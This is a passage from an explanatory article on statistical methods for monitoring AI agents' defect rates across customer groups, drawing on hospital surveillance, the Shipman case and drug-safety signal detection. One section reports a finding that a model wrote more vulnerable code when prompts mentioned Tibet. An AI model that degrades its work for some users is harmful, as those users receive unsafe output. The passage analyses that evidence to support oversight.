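Here *m* is the number of tasks per user, and ICC is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the outcomes of one user's tasks are. It is 0 if outcomes for the same user are no more alike than outcomes for different users, and 1 if each user's tasks all succeed or all fail. Dividing the total number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective number of independent tasks.

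Suppose the slice of 2,000 tasks comes from 100 users with 20 tasks each, and the ICC is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the slice gives about as much information as 690 independent tasks. This is enough to detect a rise to 8% with the 5% test, but not with the threshold for 200 slices. The same rise is about 3.6 standard errors, down from about 6 when the tasks were treated as independent.

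Heavy users increase the design effect. When users have different numbers of tasks, *m* becomes the sum of the squared task counts divided by the total number of tasks. If one user sends 500 of the 2,000 tasks and 75 others send 20 each, *m* is 140. The design effect is then 14.9, and the slice provides only as much information as about 134 independent tasks.

Losses this large occur in real data. *AMEL* (2026), a study of bias in LLM judgments, collected 8,387 scores on 63 items. The ICC was only 0.066, but with about 133 scores per item, the data held as much information as about 870 independent scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On another reading test, the standard error rose by just 10%, so the operator has to measure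 the effect for each kind of work.

Miller's method, the clustered standard error, does this without a separate estimate of the ICC:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *s* is a task's outcome, *s̄* is the average outcome, and the sum is over all ordered pairs of different tasks from the same user. If a user's tasks tend to fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

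The right grouping depends on the question. To learn how the agent treats Portuguese speakers in general, an operator should group tasks by user, because the users in the slice represent other Portuguese speakers. To learn whether the agent works badly for one particular client, the operator can use a slice with only that client and should group the client's tasks by project or file. In either case, adding more users or projects helps more than adding tasks from the same ones.

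### Comparing one change with another

Operators often want to know whether a new model version has hurt one group more than another. This requires a difference between differences:

(Portuguese after − Portuguese before) − (English after − English before)

When the tasks are split evenly between the four cells, each rate is estimated from a quarter of the data, and the difference between the two changes combines the errors in all four rates. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog run from Columbia University, gives the algebra. If σ is the standard deviation of a single outcome and *N* is the total number of tasks, the standard error is 2σ/√*N* for the overall change and 4σ/√*N* for the difference between the two changes. Detecting a difference as large as the overall change therefore takes four times as much data as detecting the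 overall change itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as much.

In the running example, detecting an overall rise from 5% to 8% takes about 2,100 tasks across both versions. Detecting that the rise was 3 points larger in Portuguese than in English would take about 8,500 tasks, and detecting a 1.5-point difference would take about 34,000. A study with 80% power to detect the overall change has 10% power to detect a difference between groups half that size. According to the post, the statistically significant estimates from a test with such low power are on average more than three times the true difference.

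The factor of sixteen assumes that the update affects both groups similarly, but a concentrated fault may affect only one. If defects rise by 3 points in Portuguese and not at all in English, the average rise is 1.5 points but the difference is 3, so the difference is no harder to detect than the average. If the English group is also very large, the operator can measure its change almost exactly and needs few more Portuguese tasks than the 1,060 per version required for a simple before-and-after comparison.

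### Partial pooling and its cost

Noisy rates from small groups are a familiar problem in health care. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, found that death rates at 152 English hospital trusts varied more among the smaller trusts, as chance alone would predict. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, divided 5,000 diabetes patients into 32 groups by gender, age and ethnicity, eight of which had fewer than ten people.

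Partial pooling makes these estimates steadier by moving each one towards the average, and it moves the noisiest ones furthest:

pooled rate = *w* × slice's rate + (1 − *w*) × average rate

*w* = τ² / (τ² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the average rate, *n* is the number of tasks in the slice, and τ is the standard deviation of the slices' true rates. The operator can estimate τ² by subtracting the variance that chance would produce from the variance of the observed rates. For example, if the observed rates of slices with 1,000 tasks each have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.69 points, then τ² is 1.2² − 0.69², and τ is about 1 point.

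Suppose the average defect rate is 5% and a slice of 100 tasks has eight defects. The variance from chance is 0.05 × 0.95 / 100, or 0.000475, and τ² is 0.01², or 0.0001. The weight *w* is therefore 0.0001 / 0.000575, or 0.17, and the pooled rate is 0.17 × 8% + 0.83 × 5%, or 5.5%. For a slice of 2,000 tasks with 160 defects, *w* is 0.81 and the pooled rate is 7.4%. Both slices have an observed rate of 8%, but the larger one has enough data to justify keeping most of its difference from the average.

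Pooling adds some bias but greatly reduces noise. Across slices of 100 tasks, the typical error would fall from 2.2 points to 0.9. Herlihy and colleagues improved on this with a regression that bases each group's estimate partly on data from groups that share an attribute with it, such as age. An operator could similarly estimate the defect rate for Portuguese refunds partly from other Portuguese tasks and other refunds. *SureMap* (2024) also treats disaggregated evaluation as estimating many group averages together.

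However, a pooled rate doesn't show whether a slice is unlucky or faulty. If the agent's true failure rate in the slice of 100 tasks is 8%, the pooled rate will still average about 5.5%. The slice would need 22 defects for its pooled rate to reach 8%. Pooling reduces the average error over all slices partly by assuming that slices like this one are rare.

This happened nationally with Hospital Compare, a website that Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, runs to help patients choose hospitals. Its model pulled small hospitals' heart-attack death rates towards the national average of about 15%. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010), in *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, found that the model underestimated how poorly these hospitals typically performed. Each small hospital had too little data to show that the model was wrong,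 but together they clearly did worse than average. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, therefore pulled each hospital's rate towards that of hospitals with similar numbers of patients. Using records from 4,289 hospitals, they predicted deaths in later months better than the original model did.

AI agents could plausibly have the same problem, since a language with few customers may also have had little training data. An operator can check by adding up the pooled estimates for all the small slices and comparing the total with the actual number of defects. If 50 slices of 100 tasks each had a defect rate of 8%, the pooled rates would predict about 276 defects, but there would be about 400. An operator who finds a gap like this should pool small slices towards each other instead of towards the overall average.

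Pooled rates are better for ranking slices and estimating how bad a fault is, but the test that raises an alarm should use the unpooled counts. For similar reasons, drug-safety analysts shrink ratios that are based on few reports.

### Planting faults to test the monitoring

Power calculations describe an ideal test, and real monitoring also has late outcomes, missing labels and unexpected correlations. An operator can measure what it actually catches by planting known faults in recorded data:

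1. Take a month of recorded outcomes and choose a slice at random.
2. Change each sound outcome in the slice to a defect with a probability of 3.2%, which raises an average rate of 5% to 8%.
3. Run the complete monitoring process on the altered data.
4. Repeat this several hundred times with different slices and random changes, and count how often the process flags the altered slice.

With 500 repeats, a measured power of 80% is accurate to within about 3.5 percentage points. The operator should also run the process on unaltered data to measure how often it raises a false alarm. Planting defects in all the tasks of a few users is a harder test than scattering them at random, and may be closer to how a real fault behaves. Altering the recorded outcomes doesn't test the LLM judge, so the operator can also damage the work itself, for example by removing the login check from some finished code,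 and see whether the judge flags the defect.

Researchers already use a similar method to evaluate tools that search for bad slices. *Domino* (2022) generates data sets in which a model does worse on a known slice, and controls how strong the pattern is. The dcbench benchmark, which *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* used, has 886 such settings, some with rare slices and others with wrong labels.

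The largest published examples come from vaccine safety. Li, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, started with 93 health problems that vaccines shouldn't cause, such as a bruised toe. They added simulated cases to patients' records in the four weeks after vaccination, enough to multiply the rate of each problem by 1.5, 2 or 4. Comparing the altered rates with those from the previous year missed at most 20% of the problems with added cases. However, the same comparison also flagged between 20% and 100% of the unaltered problems, depending on the vaccine and database, which a test using only the altered records would not have shown.

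Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data*, compared 25 variations of four types of method and corrected each for its tendency to raise false alarms. They planted effects more simply, by multiplying the estimated risks instead of adding cases. They had planned to measure how many months each method took to catch 80% of the planted effects, but almost no method reached that level during the study, so they lowered the target to 50%. Even in databases covering tens of millions of people, no method could clearly detect the weakest effects without raising more false alarms.

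It is easier to plant a fault than to make it realistic. Schuemie and colleagues assumed that their methods had the same biases whether or not a vaccine caused harm, which may not be true. An operator can also use real faults that are on record. Two studies titled *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators for Drug Safety* tested a method against known side effects of drugs. The method identified 57% of them in UK health records and 73% in US insurance claims. Both figures exclude side effects with too few cases to analyse. Low statistical power still limited the UK results, even though the researchers had chosen commonly prescribed antibiotics.

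## Testing many groups repeatedly without too many false alarms

An operator who tests many slices will get false alarms even if the agent works equally well in all of them. Testing 200 such slices once a month at the 5% significance level produces ten false alarms a month on average. If one slice is faulty, the operator gets about eleven flags, and staff spend most of their investigation time on slices where nothing is wrong.

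### Two ways to correct for many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests, as the earlier sample-size calculations did for 200 slices. With a 5% limit, the operator flags a slice only if its p-value is at most 0.05/200, or 0.00025. The correction works because the chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the separate chances, and 200 × 0.00025 is 5%. This holds even if the slices overlap.

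The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and misses fewer real faults. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged slices in which nothing is wrong. For *m* slices and a target rate *q*, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the *k*-th smallest p-value a limit of *k* × *q*/*m*.
3. Find the largest *k* whose p-value is within its limit.
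4. Flag that slice and every slice with a smaller p-value.

The table applies both methods to ten slices, each with a target of 5%.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Both |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | Both |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.015 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
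| 5 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.025 | Neither |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.030 | Neither |
| 7 to 10 | 0.27 to 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.035 to 0.050 | Neither |

An uncorrected 5% test would flag the first five slices. Benjamini-Hochberg flags the third slice, although its p-value is slightly above its limit, because the fourth is within its limit. At a threshold of 0.02, ten sound slices would produce 0.2 false alarms on average. Four slices have p-values below that threshold, so false alarms should make up no more than about 0.2/4, or 5%, of the flags.

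Benjamini-Hochberg's advantage over Bonferroni grows with the number of real faults. Suppose each of 200 slices has 1,000 tasks, and the defect rate in 20 of them has risen from 5% to 8%. Bonferroni would catch about 14 of the 20. Benjamini-Hochberg with a 10% target would catch about 18, but would also flag about two slices with no fault. If only one slice were faulty, the two methods would be almost equally strict.

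The false discovery rate is a long-run average, so the share of false flags in any one month can be much higher. In a month with no faulty slices, every flag is false, and the procedure limits the chance of raising any flag to *q*.

### When one false alarm is too many

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, choose between these kinds of error control based on the audit's purpose. They control the false discovery rate when flagging groups that a model may serve badly. They limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate when certifying that a model performs adequately for a group, because they consider that error worse than a false flag.

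An operator could similarly use the false discovery rate when drawing up a monthly list of slices whose transcripts staff should read. The operator should use the stricter standard before withdrawing an agent from a group of customers or publicly accusing a supplier.

Certifying a slice takes a lot of data. An operator might want to certify which of 200 slices have defect rates below 8%, while keeping the chance of any false certificate to 5%. A slice of 1,000 tasks would then need an observed defect rate of about 5% or less. A slice of 100 tasks would qualify only if it had no defects, which would happen less than 1% of the time if its true defect rate were 5%. Most small slices will therefore get neither a flag nor a certificate.

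Cherian and Candès tested their flagging method on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They examined around 50 overlapping groups, defined by race, sex and age, in records of 6,781 people. They looked for groups in which the tool wrongly rated people as high-risk at least 5 percentage points more often than average, and set the false discovery rate at 10%. Earlier work had found that the tool made this mistake more often for African-American defendants than for white ones. The new audit traced the problem to younger African-American defendants, but also flagged nearly every other group under 25.

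Overlapping groups share people, so their p-values are not independent, and Benjamini-Hochberg doesn't control the false discovery rate under every kind of dependence. Cherian and Candès proved that it does for overlapping groups when the outcome is yes-or-no, the baseline is known and the samples are large. In their simulations with census data, the false discovery rate stayed well below the 10% target, even when they estimated the baseline.

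A margin like the 5-point one in the COMPAS audit is also useful for monitoring agents. In a slice of 100,000 tasks, a rise in the defect rate from 5% to 5.2% is about 2.9 standard errors, which is statistically significant but may be too small to matter. An operator can instead test whether the rise exceeds a chosen tolerance. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combines such a tolerance with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure in simulated audits of 26 groups.

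### CrowdStrike's headline figure after 121 comparisons

CrowdStrike's headline result was that 27.2% of the code was vulnerable when the prompt said it was for an industrial control system in Tibet, compared with 19% for the plain prompt. With 250 answers, the standard error at a rate of 19% is 2.48 percentage points, so the rise of 8.2 points is about 3.3 standard errors. In a single planned comparison, that would be strong evidence, with a p-value of about 0.001.

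But CrowdStrike tested 121 configurations, so the Bonferroni correction requires a deviation of about 3.5 standard errors, and the headline figure is slightly below that. If none of the additions to the prompt had an effect, the chance that at least one configuration would deviate as much as the headline figure could be as high as 11%.

This calculation treats the 19% baseline as exact. If the baseline also comes from only 250 answers, it has its own sampling error, and the gap shrinks to about 2.2 standard errors. The calculation also treats the 250 answers as independent, although they are five attempts at each of 50 tasks. If mentioning Tibet affects some tasks much more than others, 50 tasks provide less information about coding in general than 250 would, so the evidence may be weaker than it looks. But both prompts used the same tasks, so comparing results within each task would remove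 the noise from differences in difficulty and could make the evidence stronger.

Pooling related prompts could provide much stronger evidence. CrowdStrike's list has 12 general contexts, such as a financial institution, and nine political settings, counting "none" as an option in each. Combining these gives 108 configurations, and 13 named organisations bring the total to 121. Each political setting therefore seems to appear in 12 configurations, which together have 3,000 answers. The difference between the Tibet answers and the 3,000 from the same contexts without a political setting would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

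There would be only eight such comparisons, so the Bonferroni correction would require a difference of about 2.7 standard errors. A rise of 3 points would be enough, compared with nearly 9 for a single configuration. The pooled comparison would also separate the effect of Tibet from that of industrial control systems, because both sets of answers would include the same contexts.

CrowdStrike may have pooled its results in this way before calling some of the effects significant, but it names no statistical test or correction and gives no pooled rates. The 27.2% figure alone doesn't establish an effect, but the unpublished data might.

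### Why daily checks raise more false alarms

Testing the same slice repeatedly causes a similar problem. An operator might add each day's outcomes to a running total and test it every evening, hoping to catch a fault early. Each extra test makes a false alarm more likely, because the total can cross the threshold by chance.

*Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes McPherson's calculations of this effect for medical trials. He showed that testing accumulating data ten times at the 5% level raises the chance of a false alarm to nearly 20%. The chance would be 40% if each test used separate data, but it is lower here because successive tests share most of their data. He also calculated that using a threshold of 1.07% for each of the ten tests would bring the overall chance back to 5%.

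That correction requires a fixed number of looks, but an operator may want to monitor an agent for as long as it runs. Repeated testing at the 5% level will eventually trigger a false alarm, even for a slice with no problem.

### A test based on betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use a sequential test, one whose error rate stays controlled however often someone checks the data. They imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that a model treats two groups differently. At each step, the gambler sees one result from each group and updates the wealth:

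new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (result in group A − result in group B)]

The results lie between 0 and 1. The number λ sets the size and direction of the bet, and the gambler must choose it before seeing the results. The test raises an alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20.

If the model treats both groups alike, the difference between the results is zero on average. Every bet is then fair, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1, even if the gambler quits on reaching 20 or on some final date, whichever comes first. Wealth can never be negative, so a chance of more than 5% of reaching 20 would make the expected wealth on quitting more than 0.05 × 20, or 1. The chance is therefore at most 5%, however late the final date. Because of this result, called Ville's inequality, an operator can check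 after every task and stop or continue for any reason.

The same method works for comparing one slice with a known baseline of 5%:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (*Y* − 0.05)]

Here *Y* is 1 for a defect and 0 otherwise. If the true defect rate is 8%, the wealth grows fastest with λ = 0.632. Each defect then multiplies the wealth by 1.6, and each sound task multiplies it by 0.968. Suppose a slice with 2,000 tasks a month receives 100 each working day:

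| Day | Defects in 100 tasks | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth at end of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.24 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.82 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.71 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.24 | 15.3 |
| 5 | 7 | 1.36 | 20.8 |

The test raises an alarm on day 5, after 38 defects in 500 tasks. An ordinary 5% test for a rise, applied every evening, would have flagged the slice on day 3, but it would also raise far more false alarms in sound slices. In a slice with five defects in every 100 tasks, the gambler's wealth would halve each day.

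When the true rate is 8%, this test raises an alarm after about 400 tasks on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% across 200 slices, the operator can apply a Bonferroni correction, which raises the threshold from 20 to 4,000. Detection then takes about 1,050 tasks on average, or roughly two weeks in this slice.

A poor choice of λ can make the test miss a fault, though it doesn't increase false alarms. With λ = 0.632, the wealth tends to shrink whenever the true rate is below about 6.4%, so the test would probably never detect a rise to 6%. Chugg and colleagues start with λ at zero and adjust it after each step, using the results so far. Average detection time then grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the groups, so a gap half as large takes a little over four times as long to detect.

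The guarantee also requires each bet to be fair given everything that has happened so far. Repeated attempts at the same broken file violate this, because after one failure another is almost certain. Seven failures in a row would multiply the wealth by 27 and could trigger an alarm by themselves. An operator can avoid this by treating all attempts at one file as a single result.

### How the betting test performed

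Chugg and colleagues tested their betting method on models trained with credit, census and health insurance data, feeding it the models' predictions one at a time. For comparison, they ran a conventional test on each new batch of results, with and without a correction for repeated testing. The uncorrected test was occasionally faster than the betting method, but only with a very high rate of false alarms. The corrected test was usually slower than the betting method.

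The team also replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test still kept false alarms within the chosen limit, but even the corrected conventional test sometimes exceeded it. A comparison between two groups remains valid if both groups' rates change together, for example because all customers send harder tasks in December. A test against a fixed 5% baseline would treat that change as a fault. The experiments used classifiers and stored data sets, so they don't show how well the method works when a live agent's outcomes arrive late or not at all.

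When λ is fixed, as in the worked example, the gambler's wealth equals the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results are at a defect rate of 8% than at 5%. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, uses the same ratio but can also declare a slice sound. *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Lauritzen, 2004) gives approximate limits of (1 − β)/α for raising an alarm and β/(1 − α) for declaring the slice sound, where β is the acceptable chance of missing the fault. With α = 5% and β = 20%, the test raises an alarm at 16 and declares the slice sound at 0.21. Among tests with error rates at least as low, it needs the fewest observations on average.

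### Cumulative sum charts

Both tests suit a fault that is present from the start. If an agent works well for a month and then deteriorates, the fixed bet reacts slowly because the gambler has already lost almost everything. After 2,000 tasks with a 5% defect rate, the wealth would typically be about one millionth of its starting value. Detecting a rise to 8% would then take more than 2,000 tasks instead of 400.

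A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by using the logarithm of the wealth as a score and never letting the score fall below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + log of the latest multiplier)

In the running example, each defect adds 0.47 to the score and each sound task subtracts 0.032. The chart raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold. A long period of good work can't lower the score so far that it hides a later fault.

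In return, the operator loses the guarantee that a sound slice will probably never raise an alarm. Because the score keeps restarting from zero, a false alarm is certain eventually, and the operator sets the threshold based on how often false alarms are tolerable. A threshold of 3, close to the logarithm of 20, would produce a false alarm about once in 3,000 tasks. A threshold of 8 would produce one in roughly half a million tasks, or about one every two and a half months across all 200,000 monthly tasks. With that threshold, the chart would detect a rise to 8% after about 900 tasks.

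### The patients of Harold Shipman

Researchers have tested these methods on the records of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor arrested in 1998. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable murder victims, most of them older women. One was an 81-year-old with a bad chest whose relatives found her dead at home in January 1986. The inquiry concluded 16 years later that Shipman must have killed her.

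Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied Wald's test to deaths among Shipman's patients aged 65 and over between 1979 and 1997. They adjusted expected deaths for the patients' risk. The test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors used for comparison.

An alarm at the end of 1985 would have come just before the 81-year-old's death, when Shipman had already killed more than 60 people. Such an alarm was only a theoretical possibility, because nobody had the necessary data on individual doctors' death rates at the time.

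The inquiry also commissioned Paul Aylin and colleagues at Imperial College London to find out whether routine monitoring was feasible. Their paper, *Following Shipman* (2003), used CUSUM charts to examine annual deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities from 1993 to 1999. Thomas (2003) explains in *Could maths have caught Shipman?* that the team converted each doctor's death rate to a scale on which normal performance had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the early 1990s, about ten more of Shipman's patients died each year than expected, an average of 1.7 on this scale. By 1998 the excess was nearly 40 deaths, or 6.6 on the scale.

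Death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors even after the team adjusted for patients' ages. The data contained little else about the patients' health, so the team allowed for wider variation between doctors than chance alone would produce. The same adjustment can matter a lot for an AI agent. If the true defect rates of sound slices vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, a slice of 2,000 tasks with an 8% defect rate is only about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, compared with 6 without the adjustment.

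Charts designed to detect a rise of two standard deviations flagged 33 doctors, including Shipman. The team estimated that this design would detect 97% of such rises, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Charts designed to detect a rise of four standard deviations flagged Shipman and 11 others. At that rate, monitoring all of the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would flag about 320 of them.

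*An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examined the records of the five of the 11 other doctors who worked in West Sussex. In the years when the charts raised alarms, these doctors had between 45% and 139% more patient deaths than expected from their patients' age and sex. Two experienced doctors reviewed the notes of 153 patients who had died and found no evidence of poor care, although in 39 cases the notes had too little detail for either reviewer to be sure that they would have signed the death certificate.

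The most likely explanation was that these doctors had unusually many patients in nursing homes. Over a third of the deaths occurred there, compared with 22% across West Sussex. The doctors with the largest shares of nursing-home deaths also had the highest death rates, but a pattern among five doctors is weak evidence. Billett and colleagues pointed out that care in nursing homes can be poor, so some of the deaths there may still have been avoidable.

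The doctors' patients really had died at unusually high rates, so these were not false alarms in the statistical sense. A stricter correction for multiple comparisons would have removed them only by raising the threshold so far that the charts missed real problems of the same size. Better data on nursing-home residents would have reduced the number of alarms without missing those problems. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommended screening with the charts, then investigating cautiously in stages.

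Hospitals in England already have such a system. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes CUSUM charts that have produced monthly alerts for 122 diagnoses and procedures since 2007. Researchers assess each alert before sending it to the hospital. Soon after the system started, its alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency care.

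## When complaints are the only data: methods from drug safety

Hospital alerts work because hospitals record every patient, including those who recover. Many people who want to check an AI agent have only complaints, and don't know how many tasks went well. Regulators and consumer groups are usually in this position, and so is a developer whose customers run the agent on their own computers.

Drug safety has the same problem. Doctors, patients and drug companies report suspected side effects to national and international databases. One of these, EudraVigilance, holds nearly 17.9 million cases, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) explains that such databases cover only people who took a drug, have limited information about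 how many people took each one, and miss many side effects. Analysts therefore can't calculate how often a drug's users suffer a given side effect. Instead they use disproportionality analysis, which looks for events that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

### Comparing complaints with other complaints

The simplest such measure is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, which Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed using the UK's Yellow Card database. Suppose a consumer group has collected 20,600 complaints about an agent, and some of them mention that the agent skipped a step:

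| | Skipped step | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal tasks | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Other tasks | 400 | 19,600 | 20,000 |

Skipped steps make up 30/600, or 5%, of the complaints about legal tasks and 400/20,000, or 2%, of the complaints about other tasks. The PRR is 5%/2%, or 2.5. To get a 95% confidence interval, the group multiplies and divides the PRR by

exp(1.96 × √(1/30 − 1/600 + 1/400 − 1/20,000)),

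which is 1.44. The interval runs from 1.7 to 3.6.

Analysts usually flag a combination if the lower end of this interval is above 1 and there are at least three reports, although some require five. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives both minimums. The legal tasks easily meet both. However, these thresholds don't correct for multiple comparisons. If the group checked 200 slices for 50 kinds of complaint, about 250 of the 10,000 combinations would pass by chance, assuming each had plenty of reports.

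A PRR of 2.5 doesn't mean that the agent skips steps 2.5 times as often in legal tasks. The same complaints could come from very different workloads:

| | Few legal tasks | Many legal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal tasks done | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Other tasks done | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Skipped-step complaints per 10,000 legal tasks | 30 | 3 |
| Skipped-step complaints per 10,000 other tasks | 4 | 4 |
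| PRR | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If there are many legal tasks, lawyers complain about skipped steps less often per task than other users do. The PRR is still high because the gap is proportionally larger for all other complaints. Since the PRR depends on those other complaints, fixing one fault can make another look worse. If fixing a formatting problem eliminated 300 of the other legal complaints, skipped steps would make up 10% of the remaining legal complaints and the PRR would double to 5.

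The reporting odds ratio (ROR) divides the odds instead of the shares, which gives (30/570)/(400/19,600), or 2.58. It is close to the PRR when the complaint is rare, but is less affected by some differences in reporting. If lawyers complain three times as readily about every kind of fault, the 30 and the 570 both triple. If all users are half as likely to report a skipped step as another fault, the 30 and the 400 both halve. The ROR stays the same in both cases. But if lawyers are especially good at noticing skipped steps, only the 30 rises, so the ROR rises too. An ROR of 2.58 could therefore mean that the agent skips more steps in legal work, or just that lawyers check for them.

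### Shrinking ratios that rest on few reports

Both ratios are unreliable when there are few reports. If complaints about skipped steps were spread across tasks like all other complaints, we would expect 430 × 600/20,600, or about 12.5, in legal tasks. The observed number is 2.4 times as large. In a slice with 0.1 expected complaints, a single complaint would give a ratio of 10.

Bayesian methods pull such ratios towards 1, much as partial pooling pulls the defect rates of small slices towards the average. A simple version assumes that the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of separate events, with an average of λ × *E*. Here *E* is the expected number and λ is the true ratio for that combination. It also assumes that λ varies between combinations according to a gamma distribution with an average of 1 and a variance of 1/α. After *O* reports, the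 best estimate of λ is

(*O* + α)/(*E* + α).

With α = 2, the ratio for legal tasks falls only from 2.4 to 2.2 (32/14.5), while the ratio for the tiny slice falls from 10 to 1.4 (3/2.1).

The gamma-Poisson shrinker, a common method in drug safety, uses a mixture of two gamma distributions, one for ordinary combinations and one for those with a real excess. It estimates both from the whole table of reports, so it can shrink a strong, well-supported signal less than a single distribution would. Two distributions may still be too few. *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2025) found that the ratios for six cholesterol drugs clustered around zero, 1 and several higher values. The paper proposes more flexible mixtures, which estimated the size of signals better in its simulations. Shrinkage can't correct a bias in who reports what, because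 it treats every report as equally informative.

### Three ways that reporting misleads

Most side effects never reach a database. *Atorvastatin‐Associated Liver Injury* cites an estimate that people report barely 5% of serious reactions. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* describes a 2011 case in which a levothyroxine product, used to treat thyroid disease, was reformulated and only some of the adverse events were reported to the health ministry. If users report every fault at the same low rate, the ratios stay about right but become less precise. Uneven reporting is worse because it can make groups look different when they aren't. If lawyers reported 10% of skipped steps and other users reported 4%, the PRR could be 2.5 even though the agent made the same mistakes equally often for both groups.

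Publicity can also change what people report. In 2017, Pharmac, the New Zealand government's pharmaceutical agency, moved 45,000 patients on the antidepressant venlafaxine to a new generic brand. Early the next year, newspapers described a small group who said the new brand worked less well and caused nausea, headaches and suicidal thoughts. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* studies this coverage as a possible cause of nocebo responses, in which people experience side effects because they expect them. People who read that an agent skips steps may likewise start checking for skipped steps. They may find real ones they would otherwise have missed, but complaints would rise even if the agent hadn't changed.

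A drug's newness has a similar effect. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes the Weber effect, in which reports about a drug rise just after its launch and then decline. Anyone comparing complaints about a new agent and an old one should therefore use the same period after each one's launch.

Masking occurs when one heavily reported problem hides another. Suppose a well-known fault in tax work adds 2,000 complaints about skipped steps to the "other tasks" row. Skipped steps then make up 2,400 of the 22,000 complaints in that row, or 10.9%. The PRR for legal tasks falls from 2.5 to 0.46, so the legal work looks unusually good even though it hasn't changed.

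*Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* found severe masking in US reports of osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue. The researchers calculated RORs for 34 control drugs with no expected link to the condition. These should have been around 1, but the median was 0.16, low enough to make a true ratio of 2.5 look like 0.4. Much of the masking came from the large number of reports about certain bone drugs and an HIV drug that was the subject of lawsuits. Removing those reports, which contained 58% of the osteonecrosis cases, raised the median to 0.38. Also removing reports about steroids raised it to 0.44.

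This case may be unusual. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites a finding that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. Complaints about an agent probably cover far fewer products and problems than a drug database, so one fault could dominate them more easily. Analysts can check for this by removing the most heavily reported fault and recalculating the other ratios. They can also look at a few slices where they expect no problem, as the osteonecrosis researchers did with their control drugs.

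Because of such biases, the same product can look very different in two databases. *Integrated pharmacovigilance of fentanyl* found 396 significant signals for the painkiller in US reports and 95 in Japanese ones. Drug abuse and product quality problems were prominent in the US reports, while the Japanese ones mostly concerned acute reactions such as slowed breathing and delirium. Complaints about the same AI agent could differ just as much between a company's support desk and a public forum for programmers.

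### Searching nested categories of complaint

Analysts also have to decide how finely to sort the complaints. A narrow category such as "skipped an approval" may have too few reports to stand out, while a broad one such as "incomplete work" may mix one real problem with many ordinary ones. Tree-based scanning tests every level at once. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* explains that analysts arrange the outcomes in a tree, with specific ones such as a paralysed bowel as leaves and broad ones such as digestive diseases as branches. The method then tests whether the outcomes on each leaf and branch, taken together, are unusually common among a drug's users.

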